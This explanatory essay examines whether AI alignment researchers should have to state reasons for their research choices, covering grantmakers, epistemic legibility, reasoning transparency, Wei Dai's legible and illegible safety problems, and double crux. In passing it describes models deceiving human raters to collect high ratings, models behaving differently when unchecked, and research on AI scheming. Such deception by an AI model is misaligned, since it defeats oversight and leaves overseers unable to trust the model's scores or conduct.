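# Explicit reasoning and hard-to-explain judgment in AI alignment research

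## Who asks alignment researchers for reasons, and why it is disputed

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems, especially ones more capable than today's, pursue what their designers or users intend. Many people in the field hold to an explicit-reasoning norm, which expects researchers to say why a line of work deserves the effort. This includes explaining their model of the problem, the evidence for the work, and which of their beliefs, if changed, would change their mind about it. Defenders of the norm think it catches people who have talked themselves into a conclusion. Critics think the best judgment about what to study often comes without a reason anyone could write down, so demanding reasons rewards people who are good at producing them.

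Suppose that a researcher asks a grantmaker for a year's salary to study how small neural networks form internal concepts, and writes that the direction "feels promising". The grantmaker asks why. She has worked with such networks for three years and has often picked experiments that succeeded without being able to justify her choice. She suspects that any reason she writes now will be made up to satisfy him, and that a more fluent applicant with a worse idea would write a better one. He has many applications to consider, and each direction feels promising to the person proposing it. He also knows that people whose income depends on a research direction are badly placed to notice when it has stopped being productive. She objects that he is judging how well she writes, while he objects that any applicant could ask for the same trust on the same terms.

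### Why a research direction is hard to check

In much of engineering, two people who disagree could settle the matter by building the thing and seeing whether it works. Alignment researchers mostly can't, or can't yet, because the systems that worry them most are considerably more capable than any now running. Nobody can test a proposed safeguard on such a system and repair it if it fails. Some researchers also think the first serious failure might leave no chance to try again. In the meantime, alignment researchers work on stand-ins: current language models, toy networks, and mathematical arguments about what a capable system would tend to do.

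Researchers disagree about whether a method that keeps today's models in line is good evidence about later ones or almost no evidence. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder since renamed, took a middle position in their 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research, which had roughly $40 million behind it. They thought that experiments on present models could clarify and reduce the risk from AI agents near human level, but they expected many current techniques to fail for systems far beyond human level. One of their examples was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A model that can deceive its raters can collect high ratings without doing what they want, so its scores could rise whether the method was working or failing. The staff also wrote that it is "extremely challenging" to reason well about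 which research approaches show the most promise.

Experts disagree sharply about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out, component by component, how a trained network computes its outputs. The field has drawn money, students and company teams. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest "misguided" and blamed it on the sentiments of the leadership of Anthropic, an AI company, and of associated grantmakers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes him and also reports that Google DeepMind is pulling back from some of its interpretability work. DeepMind's change of plan is a judgment about where effort is most useful, though, and supporters of interpretability can reasonably answer that the benefits will come later, since neither side has an experiment that would force the other to concede.

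Researchers in other fields rely on peer review while they wait for results. Alignment researchers rely on it less, partly because it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that to someone who expects artificial general intelligence to take off within two years, there is no time to stand around writing. Hilton was explaining why people skip papers, but the same time pressure also discourages explicit reasoning, since a careful account of one's reasons takes time to write.

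### How the norm took hold

The expectation is older than most of the field's present institutions. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began writing the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and in early 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, starting it with his posts from Overcoming Bias. LessWrong now describes itself as an online forum and community dedicated to improving human reasoning and decision-making. Its original About page started from the heuristics and biases program in cognitive psychology, which it credited with exposing dozens of major flaws in human thinking.

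If people make errors they cannot detect in themselves, their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. One such error is motivated reasoning, in which what people want to conclude steers their reasoning, usually without their noticing. This concern readily leads to a norm that writers should lay out their steps, so that readers have a chance to find the bad one. Later writers call this openness to checking epistemic legibility.

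Yudkowsky had already founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit around which alignment research first developed. According to Transformer, many of today's prominent researchers credit his writing with helping to bring them into the field. Much of the first generation probably learned about alignment, and how to argue, from his writing.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), also a nonprofit, turned the reading into exercises. By its own count, it ran about 60 workshops of four and a half days each between 2012 and early 2020, and it has recently begun inviting people again (CFAR, 2025). In a CFAR fundraising update, someone who worked on the center through those years, at first at Yudkowsky's suggestion, recalls wanting to give people who worked on AI risk a community where they would feel less alienated. The writer attributes a break with the old approach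 to a change of mind "about something hard to articulate". So a person can spend eight years promoting careful reasoning techniques and still make a large decision for reasons that are hard to state.

### Who does the asking

Readers are the first to ask alignment researchers for reasons, in comment threads on LessWrong and on the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot for technical work. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, presented the forum as a hub for research and discussion that would make it easier for new people to start. Within about three years, several hundred researchers had contributed some two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, according to the forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* (2021). To become a member, an author must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of strong alignment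 work to LessWrong. A job in alignment is not enough. A newcomer without friends in the field therefore has to earn that trust through written argument.

Grantmakers ask researchers for reasons when deciding what to fund. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It has granted more than $205 million since January 2024 for what it calls "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. It states what it wants from applicants most plainly in its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026 and concerned policy and technical governance more than alignment itself. Assessors looked first for a plausible strategy by which the project would make a catastrophe less likely or less severe, a track record, and strategic judgment,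 under which they listed "reasoning transparency".

Funders call that plausible strategy a theory of change. The narrower term here is theory of impact, a stated account of how a piece of research would reduce risk from AI. For interpretability, one such account might have three steps, each open to dispute: researchers learn to read a model's internal states, they can then spot a model that is deceiving its overseers, and the developer holds back a model that fails the check.

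Not every funder insists on a clear theory of impact. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* says that its staff are most excited by projects that have one, but will still back a project they believe in when the case for impact is vaguer. Funders also use unstated judgment themselves. Coefficient Giving concedes that philanthropy has poor feedback loops, and that even where it can measure results it relies on the "qualitative judgment and experience of our program officers". It described its 2025 list of technical research areas as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". The researcher in the exchange above could fairly ask why she has to justify her hunches in writing when the grantmaker doesn't have to justify his. He could answer that he has to choose among applicants somehow, and that his salary, unlike hers, doesn't come from the project.

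Mentors ask for reasons as part of training. MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and reports over 500 researchers and more than 100 mentors since late 2021 (MATS, 2026). In one set of instructions, MATS told participants to write a research plan containing a threat model (an account of how advanced AI might cause harm), a theory of how the project would reduce that harm, the main ways the project could fail, and a justification for choosing it. The organizers expected the plan to take five to eight hours. About three quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension. Entry depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of milestones, which have included the plan or a similar proposal.

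Hiring teams have more ways to assess a candidate's judgment. MATS uses reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, most of which assess applicants' abilities more than their reasoning. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently recruited for his team Dovetail, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knows is "just so much easier", because he has to vet a stranger from the internet. A colleague who has watched a person work can vouch for judgment that the person has never put into words. Candidates whom no one on the hiring team knows therefore face the most pressure to explain their reasons.

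Alignment researchers are now often asked for their reasons inside AI companies. Cutting-edge models take more computing power than universities can pay for, and companies do a growing share of safety research themselves. Many of the field's teachers also work at these companies, and the call for the MATS program that starts in January 2027 lists mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Company researchers may have to explain their reasons to a manager as well as to their peers, when their pay depends on the product being discussed, and they may not be free to publish their answers. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed drafts closely, and that comments from outside the research team were mostly about how a paper would look. If this one person's account is accurate, outside readers sometimes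 see a company researcher's reasons only after other people have chosen among them.

### Two hypotheses

The researcher in the exchange claims to have tacit knowledge, which a person can use reliably without being able to state it fully. For example, a programmer might glance at an error and open the right file without being able to say what gave it away. The most important kind here is research taste, the skill of judging which problems and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are in. People who train alignment researchers treat it as distinct from skill at explaining. When MATS asked participants in its winter 2023–24 program how much they had improved, it listed research taste and constructing a theory of impact separately. Participants reported average gains of 1.35 and 1.25 points out of ten, respectively. Self-ratings are weak evidence of how much anyone learned, but the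 organizers evidently thought that a person could improve at one without improving at the other.

One hypothesis is that the norm of asking for reasons exposes motivated reasoning. A researcher who has to write out how an experiment would lead to a safer AI system may notice a missing step, or a reader may. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who reviewed studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals. They warn that people who sincerely fear AI may over-interpret evidence of scheming, especially when a small, overlapping set of authors from one close community writes most of the papers. They compare the situation to research from 50 years ago that claimed to teach language to apes.

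The other hypothesis is that the norm penalizes good judgment that is hard to state. A researcher with good taste would give weak reasons and lose the grant, or switch to a project that is easier to defend. Someone with poor taste who argues well would get funded by writing a justification for a conclusion reached on other grounds.

Both claims can be true because they concern different people. In a made-up example, 100 researchers apply for grants, and 40 of them have sound judgment about their chosen direction. Half of those 40 can explain it well, and a third of the other 60 can produce an explanation that the grantmaker can't fault. If he funds everyone with a good explanation, he funds 40 people, 20 of whom have sound judgment. That is 50 percent, compared with about 40 percent if he chose at random. He rejects 40 applicants with weak judgment, but also 20 with sound judgment.

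Now suppose the 60 are as good at explaining themselves as the 40, so that half of each group does it well. He funds 50 people, and 20 of them have sound judgment. That is 40 percent, no better than drawing names from a hat, and the same 20 good researchers still go unfunded. The norm improves his choices only to the extent that people with sound judgment can explain themselves more often than people without it. The number of good researchers he misses depends only on how many of them can't explain themselves.

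The sum leaves out people who drop a project because they tried to write down the case for it and couldn't, which would count in the norm's favor if the project was weak and against it if the project was strong. It also treats soundness as a fixed trait, though one researcher may have excellent instincts about experiments and a view driven by motivated reasoning of whether her employer makes the world safer. And nobody can yet replace the invented figures with real ones for alignment, because telling the 40 from the 60 would require feedback that the field lacks.

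## Epistemic legibility: reasoning that others can check

A grantmaker who can't wait for results can still examine an applicant's reasons, though some reasons are much easier to examine than others. Elizabeth Van Nostrand named this ease of examination in *Epistemic Legibility* (2022). She checks the claims in nonfiction books for her blog, and she came to value books that made this easy. A work is legible in her sense if a reader can easily find the claims its conclusions depend on and see how to check them. She writes that "being easy to argue with is a virtue, separate from being correct".

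She illustrates the point with three sentences about England. One gives the country's GDP in 1700 as $890,324,890, and names a technique for interpreting tax records and a reference where the records appear. She got the number by banging on her keyboard, so it is almost certainly false. But a reader can open the reference, apply the technique, compare results and identify where any error arose. Another sentence, "Historically, England was rich", is probably true in some sense, but a reader can't check it without knowing the century, the measure of wealth and the countries England was richer than. If the reader finds a century of famine, the writer can answer that she meant a different one. "Historically, England was richer than France" falls in between, because it supplies a comparison but no date, measure or source.

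A false claim stated precisely can therefore be more legible than a true one stated vaguely. Van Nostrand thinks the psychologist Carol Dweck's book *Mindset* is badly wrong, but also thanks Dweck for making it so easy to attack. Dweck described exactly what her experimenters told children after a set of problems. They said the children had done very well, then praised some for being smart and others for working hard. Because of that description, the blogger Scott Alexander could object that changing three words in a sentence was too slight an intervention to have the large effects she reported, and Van Nostrand could make a different objection, that the experimenters had lied to the children about their scores.

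She contrasts this with the early advice on covid from the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. By her account, both said that the virus could not be airborne because its particles were larger than 5 microns, and neither said where that limit came from. A citation would have saved most of the dozens to hundreds of hours that a researcher later spent tracing it. The researcher concluded that the limit probably came from studies of tuberculosis, which has to get deeper into the lungs than most pathogens do.

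### What makes a text checkable

Van Nostrand's advice to writers includes most of the features below. The last comes from a reader who commented on her essay.

- The writer says what she believes and puts numbers, even very rough ones, in place of "probably" and "a lot". Her reader can then tell whether he disagrees with her at all. Van Nostrand has seen very long arguments end suddenly when both sides gave figures.
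- She names the evidence for each belief, which may be a trial, a personal experience, a gut feeling or the word of someone she trusts. Van Nostrand accepts all of these as long as the writer labels them, because a reader will weigh a gut feeling differently from a trial.
- She makes the evidence easy to reach, with page numbers and free sources, so that confirming a claim takes minutes.
- She sets out the steps between evidence and conclusion. Someone who accepts the evidence can still reject an inference, and doesn't have to take or leave the whole argument.
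- She defines the terms that matter, especially technical ones that look like ordinary words. Otherwise readers may go away thinking they have understood her when they haven't.
- She says whether an example is evidence or only an illustration. If she would change her mind on learning that the example was false, it is evidence. Readers needn't spend time refuting an illustration.
- She ranks her reasons and says which one would damage her conclusion most if it proved false. A critic then knows where to start. (A reason whose loss would change her mind is a crux.)

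Readers will find it hard to tell whether a text has these features until they try to check it. Van Nostrand first read *Against the Grain*, the political scientist James C. Scott's book about the earliest states, in 2019, and expected it to be the easiest check she had ever done because Scott labeled his sources and inferences so well. About two years later, she looked up his date for the first walled, territorial state and found a walled city 3,000 years older. She needed his definition of a state to know whether this mattered, but he had given none in the preface, the introduction or the first three chapters.

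Writers can also fake the features of legible writing. Van Nostrand describes advertisements for alternative medicine that open with exact, well-cited neuron counts but never explain how the pill affects neurons.

Legibility also depends on the reader. Van Nostrand praises the historian Bret Devereaux for an essay on how unequal Sparta was, which cites ancient authors on the killing of slaves and separates the facts from what he infers. Devereaux never argues that slavery is bad, because modern readers don't need him to, but the essay would be useless for persuading someone who disagreed. Similarly, an alignment researcher saves time on the AI Alignment Forum by taking it for granted that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but loses readers elsewhere by doing so.

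### What a writer should disclose

Five years earlier, Open Philanthropy had asked for something similar in Luke Muehlhauser's *Reasoning Transparency* (2017). Muehlhauser starts from a question readers have about any analysis: "How should I update my view in response to this?" He recommends that writers open with a summary linked to the longer arguments, show which considerations matter most, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it. He lists seventeen kinds of support, including careful study of research the writer feels qualified to assess, a skim of research the writer doesn't feel qualified to assess, and "a vague impression".

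The person who reposted Muehlhauser's guide on the Effective Altruism Forum treated reasoning transparency and epistemic legibility as roughly the same value. The two overlap a good deal, but Muehlhauser asks writers to disclose more about themselves, including their level of expertise, their biases and conflicts of interest, the shortcuts they took, and what they believed before they started. This information helps readers who have no time to check the argument decide how far to trust the writer.

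Writers who can't fully explain a judgment can still say how they reached it. Muehlhauser published a table comparing several species on four factors, alongside his probabilities that each species is conscious. He told readers that he had produced the probabilities by intuition, then asked himself what seemed to be influencing them, and only then filled in the table. Without that note, readers would have assumed that he had calculated the probabilities from the table. He also cites Open Philanthropy's work on AI, in which staff wrote that their reasons for one judgment "cannot be easily summarized" and came from reading and many informal conversations. Muehlhauser considers this transparent because readers know what kind of support the claim has, even though they can't examine it.

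*A Sketch of Good Communication* (Pace, 2018) asks people to share the causal models behind their estimates, which Muehlhauser lets a writer withhold. Pace had watched people trade dates for the arrival of human-level AI, and thought the interesting disagreements were about the models behind the dates. In his example, one person gives a probability of 0.3 that such AI will arrive within 25 years, and another gives 0.6. The first has reasons from neuroscience to think the problem is very hard, and assumes that the second thinks it is easy. As they talk, the first learns that the second expects money and excitement to draw the best researchers into the field within about ten years, and expects a few of them to achieve more than a crowd of average ones. The first accepts this point, adds it to what he already knew, and ends up expecting AI sooner than the second does.

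If the two had averaged their numbers, they would have settled on 0.45. By exchanging models, the first person moved from 0.3 to something above 0.6, a figure neither of them held at the start. Pace thinks the worst response is to adopt an expert's number and throw away one's own model, because a person who does that can no longer notice when the number makes no sense to them. He also says the hardest and most important communication is about deep intuitions. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that some knowledge can't readily be communicated at all, and Pace conceded that his essay was missing something there.

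None of these writers wants researchers to explain everything. Muehlhauser's extreme case is a 125-endnote review of the Against Malaria Foundation by the charity evaluator GiveWell, and he says most analysts shouldn't go that far. Open Philanthropy's *How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* rejects near-comprehensive explanation as a goal for a funder, though it describes the goal as suitable for GiveWell, which exists to advise the public. Van Nostrand also lists drawbacks: explaining takes time, precise prose is dull and gives hostile readers openings, and early criticism harms what she calls "butterfly ideas". The researcher who told her grantmaker that her project "feels promising" came closer to these standards than she might think, because she labeled a gut feeling as one. But she was also asking for a year's salary, and Van Nostrand considers it an "extremely valid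 criticism" of a call to action that its audience can't see the grounds for it.

### Reasoning, research and problems

People in the field call different things illegible, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another. A person's reasoning is illegible when others can't see what she concludes or why. A body of research is illegible when outsiders can't readily see its value or the judgment behind it. A mathematician's research on idealized agents may be illegible in this sense even if every proof is written out, since a grantmaker can follow the proofs and still not know whether the theorems matter.

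In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a safety problem illegible when the company leaders and officials who decide whether to release an AI system find it obscure or hard to understand. Dai is a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography. Forethought, which interviewed him on its podcast, describes illegible problems as crucial issues that almost nobody is paying attention to.

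The three don't always occur together. Every AI company knows that its models mustn't help terrorists build weapons, but a researcher could choose to work on that problem because of a hunch she can't explain. Another researcher could give clear, numbered reasons for working on a problem that no official has heard of.

Dai claims that solving visible problems may do little good, or even harm. Leaders are unlikely to release a system with a safety problem they can see, but they may well release one with problems they can't see. Solving a visible problem therefore removes an obstacle to release and leaves less time to work on the hidden ones. Suppose companies would need ten years to solve the last visible problem holding back a release, and researchers need eight years to solve a dangerous problem no executive has noticed. If new researchers solve the visible problem in five years, the system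 comes out three years before anyone can fix the hidden one. Dai concludes that the most valuable work is making hidden problems visible, which he thinks is almost as good as solving them.

At first he gave no examples of hidden problems because he thought most people wouldn't understand them or would dismiss them. After several requests, he published a list, *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* (2025). One entry is the possibility that AI will give people so much power that it corrupts their values. Another is that human morality may often arise from status games, so an AI system that faithfully served it could produce frightening results.

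Several commenters doubted that leaders would hold back a release because of a visible problem. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving xAI's chatbot, Grok. That is thin evidence about what leaders would do with a much more dangerous system, and another commenter thought that current releases weren't dangerous enough to test the question. Dai replied that his argument still works if "legible" is replaced with "actually likely to gate deployment". The argument does work with that change, but it then covers only problems that would stop a release, and someone has to identify those problems.

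Other critics accepted that leaders might wait but denied that visible and hidden problems compete. Dai himself reports the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that work on present models, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, builds knowledge that researchers will need later for the hidden problems. A commenter added that problems tend to become visible when people can demonstrate them in experiments, which is also when they become easier to solve. Dai had compared visible and hidden problems of equal difficulty, but on this view few such pairs exist. The same commenter discussed the case that had prompted the post, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic. The commenter argued that without Carlsmith's help, Anthropic would release its models just as soon, but with a worse version of the document that sets out how they should behave.

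A commenter who largely sided with Dai had a different worry, that the way people make progress on visible problems often makes the hidden ones worse. His main example was also reinforcement learning from human feedback, so he and Christiano disagree about whether the same technique helps with the deeper problem. Dai's argument doesn't settle which of them is right. The strong conclusion, that visible work does harm, holds only if visible problems cause a real delay and work on them does little to help with hidden ones. Nobody in the discussion measured either. The weaker conclusion, that hidden problems get too little attention, needs only the plausible premise that people neglect what they can't see.

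Neither conclusion excuses a researcher from explaining her choices. Dai's problems are hidden from executives and officials, but a researcher can still describe them to her colleagues, as Dai has done for years, and his remedy is more explanation. Someone who has heard no reasons can't distinguish an important problem that nobody else can see from an imaginary one. A commenter who asked Dai for examples suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason. Another comment, on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, assumed that alignment work at AI companies is nearly always on visible problems, but made an exception for employees "who can give reasons" why theirs isn't.

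Dai's argument does count against using the norm carelessly. He expects problems that officials can't see to be hard for funders to see as well. Grantmakers who assume that any problem they can't understand doesn't exist will make predictable mistakes. Dai wants decision-makers to assume that some important problems are invisible even to their advisers.

### The case for the norm, premise by premise

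Put together, these writers' arguments for asking researchers for reasons have three premises:

1. When writers state their claims, evidence and steps, people find mistakes that would otherwise survive.
2. Readers who can check a claim don't have to take the writer's word for it.
3. Researchers can build on work whose grounds they can see, and repair it when one of those grounds gives way.

If all three hold, and the benefits are worth the writer's time, then researchers should expect reasons from one another.

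Dai's post is decent evidence that stating reasoning exposes mistakes. He writes that these considerations had probably guided his choice of problems before he was conscious of them, and that he felt "inexplicably bad" about Carlsmith's move until the argument came to him one morning. Nobody could have objected to the feeling alone, but once he wrote the argument down, commenters quickly identified its assumption about leaders as the doubtful part. Neither he nor they can be sure that the argument caused the feeling. Writers sometimes find their own mistakes this way too. One of Van Nostrand's commenters said that writing legibly had shown him how weak some of his beliefs were.

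But readers still have to check the reasoning. Van Nostrand admits that she is more likely to walk away from an illegible argument than to answer it, so clear writers get more criticism than vague ones. This is a reason to expect clarity from everyone, because otherwise writers benefit from being vague. Readers also don't always notice the evidence in front of them. The blogger dynomight, whom another commenter quotes, cited dozens of papers in a post on the harms of humidifiers, and for months readers complained that he had cited none. The complaints stopped when he rewrote the post in a gentler tone.

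In alignment, finding an unsupported step in an argument often doesn't settle what to do. A grantmaker may see that a project depends on small networks resembling large future ones, but he still has to decide whether to fund it without knowing if they will.

The premise about trust is only partly true. No donor will follow up all 125 of GiveWell's endnotes, and one who checks five is trusting GiveWell about the rest. That donor is also trusting GiveWell not to have left out inconvenient studies, which can't be checked from the endnotes. Muehlhauser evidently expects this, since he wants writers to disclose their biases. One of Pace's commenters added that learning an expert's whole model can take more effort than it is worth, and may be impossible, in which case it is sensible to go with the expert's opinion. A legible text lets readers choose what to check and what to take on trust. This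 choice is most useful when the writer has no track record, as is usual in alignment.

Dai was astonished that nobody seemed to have written his argument down in two or three decades of discussion. Several commenters replied that it was already implicit in what people were doing, and one traced its core to a 2023 talk by the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris. If they are right, many researchers had the idea, but a newcomer who didn't know them had no easy way to learn it, dispute it or build on it.

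The demand for reasons takes up researchers' time and may also stop them from sharing unfinished ideas. *No, you need to write clearer*, a post aimed solely at people in alignment, acknowledges in a note added in October 2023 that it ignored how people should post ideas that are half-baked or hard to describe.

### One justification, rewritten

Suppose that the researcher who studies small networks had sent her grantmaker this:

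> Understanding how small networks form concepts feels promising. The area is neglected, and it could be really important for detecting deceptive AI.

He asks her to try again, and she writes:

> I want to test whether I can predict when in training a small network learns a given concept. In three years I have run 60 experiments on such networks. I chose 20 of them on hunches I couldn't justify. Someone later built on the results of 12 of those 20, and of 10 of the other 40. I have attached my notebooks. I think there is a 60 percent chance that the method will work on a language model a hundred times larger, but I haven't tried it. If it works, an overseer might be able to catch a model as it learns to tell when nobody is checking its answers. I have no evidence for that last step. If the method fails on two of the first three larger models, I will stop. I can't say why I prefer this question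 to several similar ones. It's a gut feeling that I think comes from those experiments.

The figures are made up, but they show how much of such a case a grantmaker could check.

| What she wrote | What the grantmaker can do with it |
|---|---|
| 12 of 20 hunches paid off, against 10 of 40 other choices | Count them in the notebooks and ask the people who built on the results. He may not be able to tell whether she decided afterwards which choices had been hunches. |
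| 60 percent chance on larger models | Wait for the result. A single outcome won't show whether 60 was the right number. |
| She will stop after two failures out of three | Hold her to it. |
| An overseer might catch a model learning to deceive | Dispute the step. Nobody can test it yet on the systems that matter. |
| She prefers this question on a gut feeling | Nothing directly. Her record is some evidence about how good her hunches are. |

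She dropped the claim that the area is neglected after she looked for evidence and found two other groups doing similar work. She caught that mistake before he could.

A fluent applicant with a worse idea could copy much of this, including the sentence about deception and a probability that sounds modest. He would have more trouble producing three years of notebooks, and promising to stop would be riskier for him because his project is more likely to fail the test. The notebooks and the promise therefore help the grantmaker tell the two applicants apart, and neither depends much on how well the applicant writes. But a newcomer with equally good instincts has no notebooks. She can offer a stopping rule, but the grantmaker will learn from it only after paying for the first few experiments.

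## Cruxes and double crux

By promising to stop if two of her three experiments fail, the researcher has told her grantmaker one of her cruxes. A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change her mind about the project. This one is that her method will carry over to larger models. The grantmaker may not share this crux. He may already expect the method to carry over, but doubt that any developer would hold back a model because of what the method revealed. In that case, all three experiments could succeed without changing his opinion of the project.

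They would make more progress with a double crux, a statement they disagree about that is a crux for both of them. CFAR taught people to search for one at its workshops. Duncan Sabien's *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, gives the formal version. Two people who disagree about a statement A look for a statement B that they also disagree about and that could change either person's mind about A.

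In one of Sabien's examples, two people disagree about whether schools should have uniforms, and their double crux is whether uniforms prevent bullying. Once both accept that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and shouldn't if they don't, Sabien considers the exercise a success, even though they still disagree about whether schools should have them. They have replaced a question about what schools should do with one that research could answer. Sabien's aim is "agreement on a shared causal model of the world", and he treats agreement on the conclusion as a bonus.

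Sabien thinks ordinary arguments rarely get this far because people are trying to win them. Someone who wants to win has a reason to hide what would change her mind. She might bury her real crux in a long list of supporting points and let her opponent waste his time on the rest. But each person knows the structure of their own beliefs much better than the other does, so if both want the truth, they can save a lot of guesswork by telling each other which points would change their minds.

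### The five steps

The handbook breaks the search into five steps.

1. The two people find a disagreement. They may hold opposite beliefs, or one may think a claim 60 percent likely and the other 90.
2. They make it concrete. They define their terms, pick a specific case, and where possible argue about what to do instead of what to believe. "Is interpretability promising?" might become "Should this funder pay for this project for a year?"
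3. They look for double cruxes. Each can list their own cruxes and compare lists, or they can work aloud, saying what it would take to make them stop believing each claim.
4. They test a candidate by imagining it true and then false, and noticing whether they hesitate over what is supposed to follow. A researcher who pictures her method failing on large models, and finds that she still wants to continue, has learned that this wasn't her crux.
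5. They repeat the search. A promising candidate often depends on something deeper, and they carry on until they reach a fact to look up or an experiment to run.

Sometimes defining the terms is enough. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s. His analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but Kent discovered that the probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

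Sabien doesn't recommend the method for every dispute, since people may be short of time, on bad terms, or arguing about something that doesn't matter. He also calls the chapter tentative and says the technique has not yet been formally studied. One reader of the chapter found another limit when he and some fellow practitioners argued over a question much like whether a surgeon was cutting a patient correctly. None of them knew the subject, and they kept looking for a crux in their own beliefs when they should have opened a textbook. Alignment researchers often have no textbook to consult, so they could make the same mistake for longer without noticing.

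### Cruxes in probabilities

Few people are certain about questions like these, so it helps to restate the idea in probabilities. If a person's beliefs are consistent, her confidence in A satisfies

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

where P(A | B) is how likely she thinks A is if B is true. Suppose that Ann and Ben disagree about whether interpretability will help overseers catch a deceptive model. Call that A, and let B be the claim that present methods will work on the largest models. Ann thinks A is 0.8 likely if B is true and 0.2 likely if it is false, and she gives B a probability of 0.9. Ben's figures are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2.

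Ann: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Ben: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.22

They start 0.52 apart. If they learned whether B is true, they would be 0.10 apart either way, because they already nearly agree on the conditional probabilities, which represent their causal model. Most of the gap, 0.42 out of 0.52, comes from their disagreement about how likely B is.

Ann and Ben both have a reason to want the test. Ann is 90 percent sure it will bring Ben up to 0.7, and Ben is 80 percent sure it will bring Ann down to 0.2.

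Now take a weaker consideration, C, that a leading AI company will expand its interpretability team next year. Ann gives C a probability of 0.6, and Ben gives it 0.4. Both would be a little more hopeful about interpretability if C turned out to be true.

| What they learn | Ann's P(A) | Ben's P(A) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| B is true | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| B is false | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
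| C is true | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| C is false | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

If the whole disagreement consisted of dozens of considerations like C, settling any one of them would barely change Ann's or Ben's view, so they would have no double crux to find.

### Beliefs that rest on many things

Critics of double crux think most carefully considered beliefs are like this. One of them argued the point with CFAR staff in 2017, using as examples his own opinions on whether MIRI was doing good work, whether God exists, and whether Britain should raise its top rate of tax. Each opinion rested on many considerations, and he would often stay on the same side even if he lost the strongest one. If cruxes are rare for beliefs of this kind, double cruxes must be rarer, because two people have to share one.

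Two people can also have different cruxes. The critic had bet money with the researcher Carl Shulman on whether MIRI was doing good research. He expected to change his mind about MIRI if he lost, but he saw no reason for Shulman to do the same if Shulman lost.

He also worked out a test of whether the cruxes people name are real. On the strict definition, someone who stopped believing B would stop believing A. For her, then, A can't be true unless B is, so she can't consistently be more confident of A than of B. The researcher who studies small networks gave a 60 percent chance that her method would work on larger models. If she also said that the project would be useless unless the method worked on them, and that she was 90 percent sure the project would be useful, she would contradict herself. She could still think that a 60 percent chance was worth a year's salary. The critic predicted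 that more than a quarter of the cruxes people named would fail this test, and offered five-to-one odds on it.

Even B in the example of Ann and Ben isn't a crux in the strict sense, since Ann would still give A a probability of 0.2 without it. The critic would call B a strong consideration. He worried that people who learn to look for cruxes will give one consideration too much weight. He also thought that anyone who finds a crux for a controversial opinion should be suspicious of how they formed that opinion. He preferred the way good philosophers argue, where each person names the considerations that matter most to them, and they rank these by how much discussing each is likely to change someone's view, then move on to the next when progress slows.

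A CFAR instructor who had spent much of the previous year developing the method conceded part of this. He agreed that people often fail to find a double crux, and said that they can make progress with a crux that only one of them holds. But he had found that disputes come down to one consideration more often than people expect, especially when two people with similar goals disagree about what to do. He thought this happens because they take different background facts for granted. In a lightly fictionalized case, someone accepted all the evidence about the harm from global warming and still didn't care about cutting emissions, because they expected warming so severe that only geoengineering would help. The evidence was a reason to cut emissions only if cuts could still help, and neither side had mentioned that assumption.

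The same instructor had seen the method completely resolve some disagreements, but mostly among CFAR staff. He thought most of its everyday value came from asking oneself "what would change my mind?" and from having a short word, "crux", for the answer. He wasn't convinced that double crux was the best framework, and more often used methods that require nothing from the other person.

A less conciliatory colleague of his complained that critics were ignoring several hundred people who had learned the method at workshops, and that few of the critics had tried it with a skilled partner. He also thought it unfair to compare an afternoon's class with the habits of philosophers who had practiced argument for years.

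CFAR had figures from those classes. In one set, 124 people worked in pairs for about 20 minutes, with instructors on hand, and 49 percent said they had found a double crux. Those who did rated the value of their conversations at 8.08 out of ten, compared with 7.56 for everyone else. So double cruxes weren't rare at workshops, at least by the participants' own loose standard. But people who found none liked their conversations nearly as much, which fits the critic's suspicion that most of the benefit comes from curiosity and goodwill. These were also self-ratings from people who had chosen to attend and had picked topics to suit the exercise. The critic compared CFAR's trust in such evidence to a chiropractor's insistence on having seen the treatment work. The comparison is harsh, but it is hard to answer without a control group.

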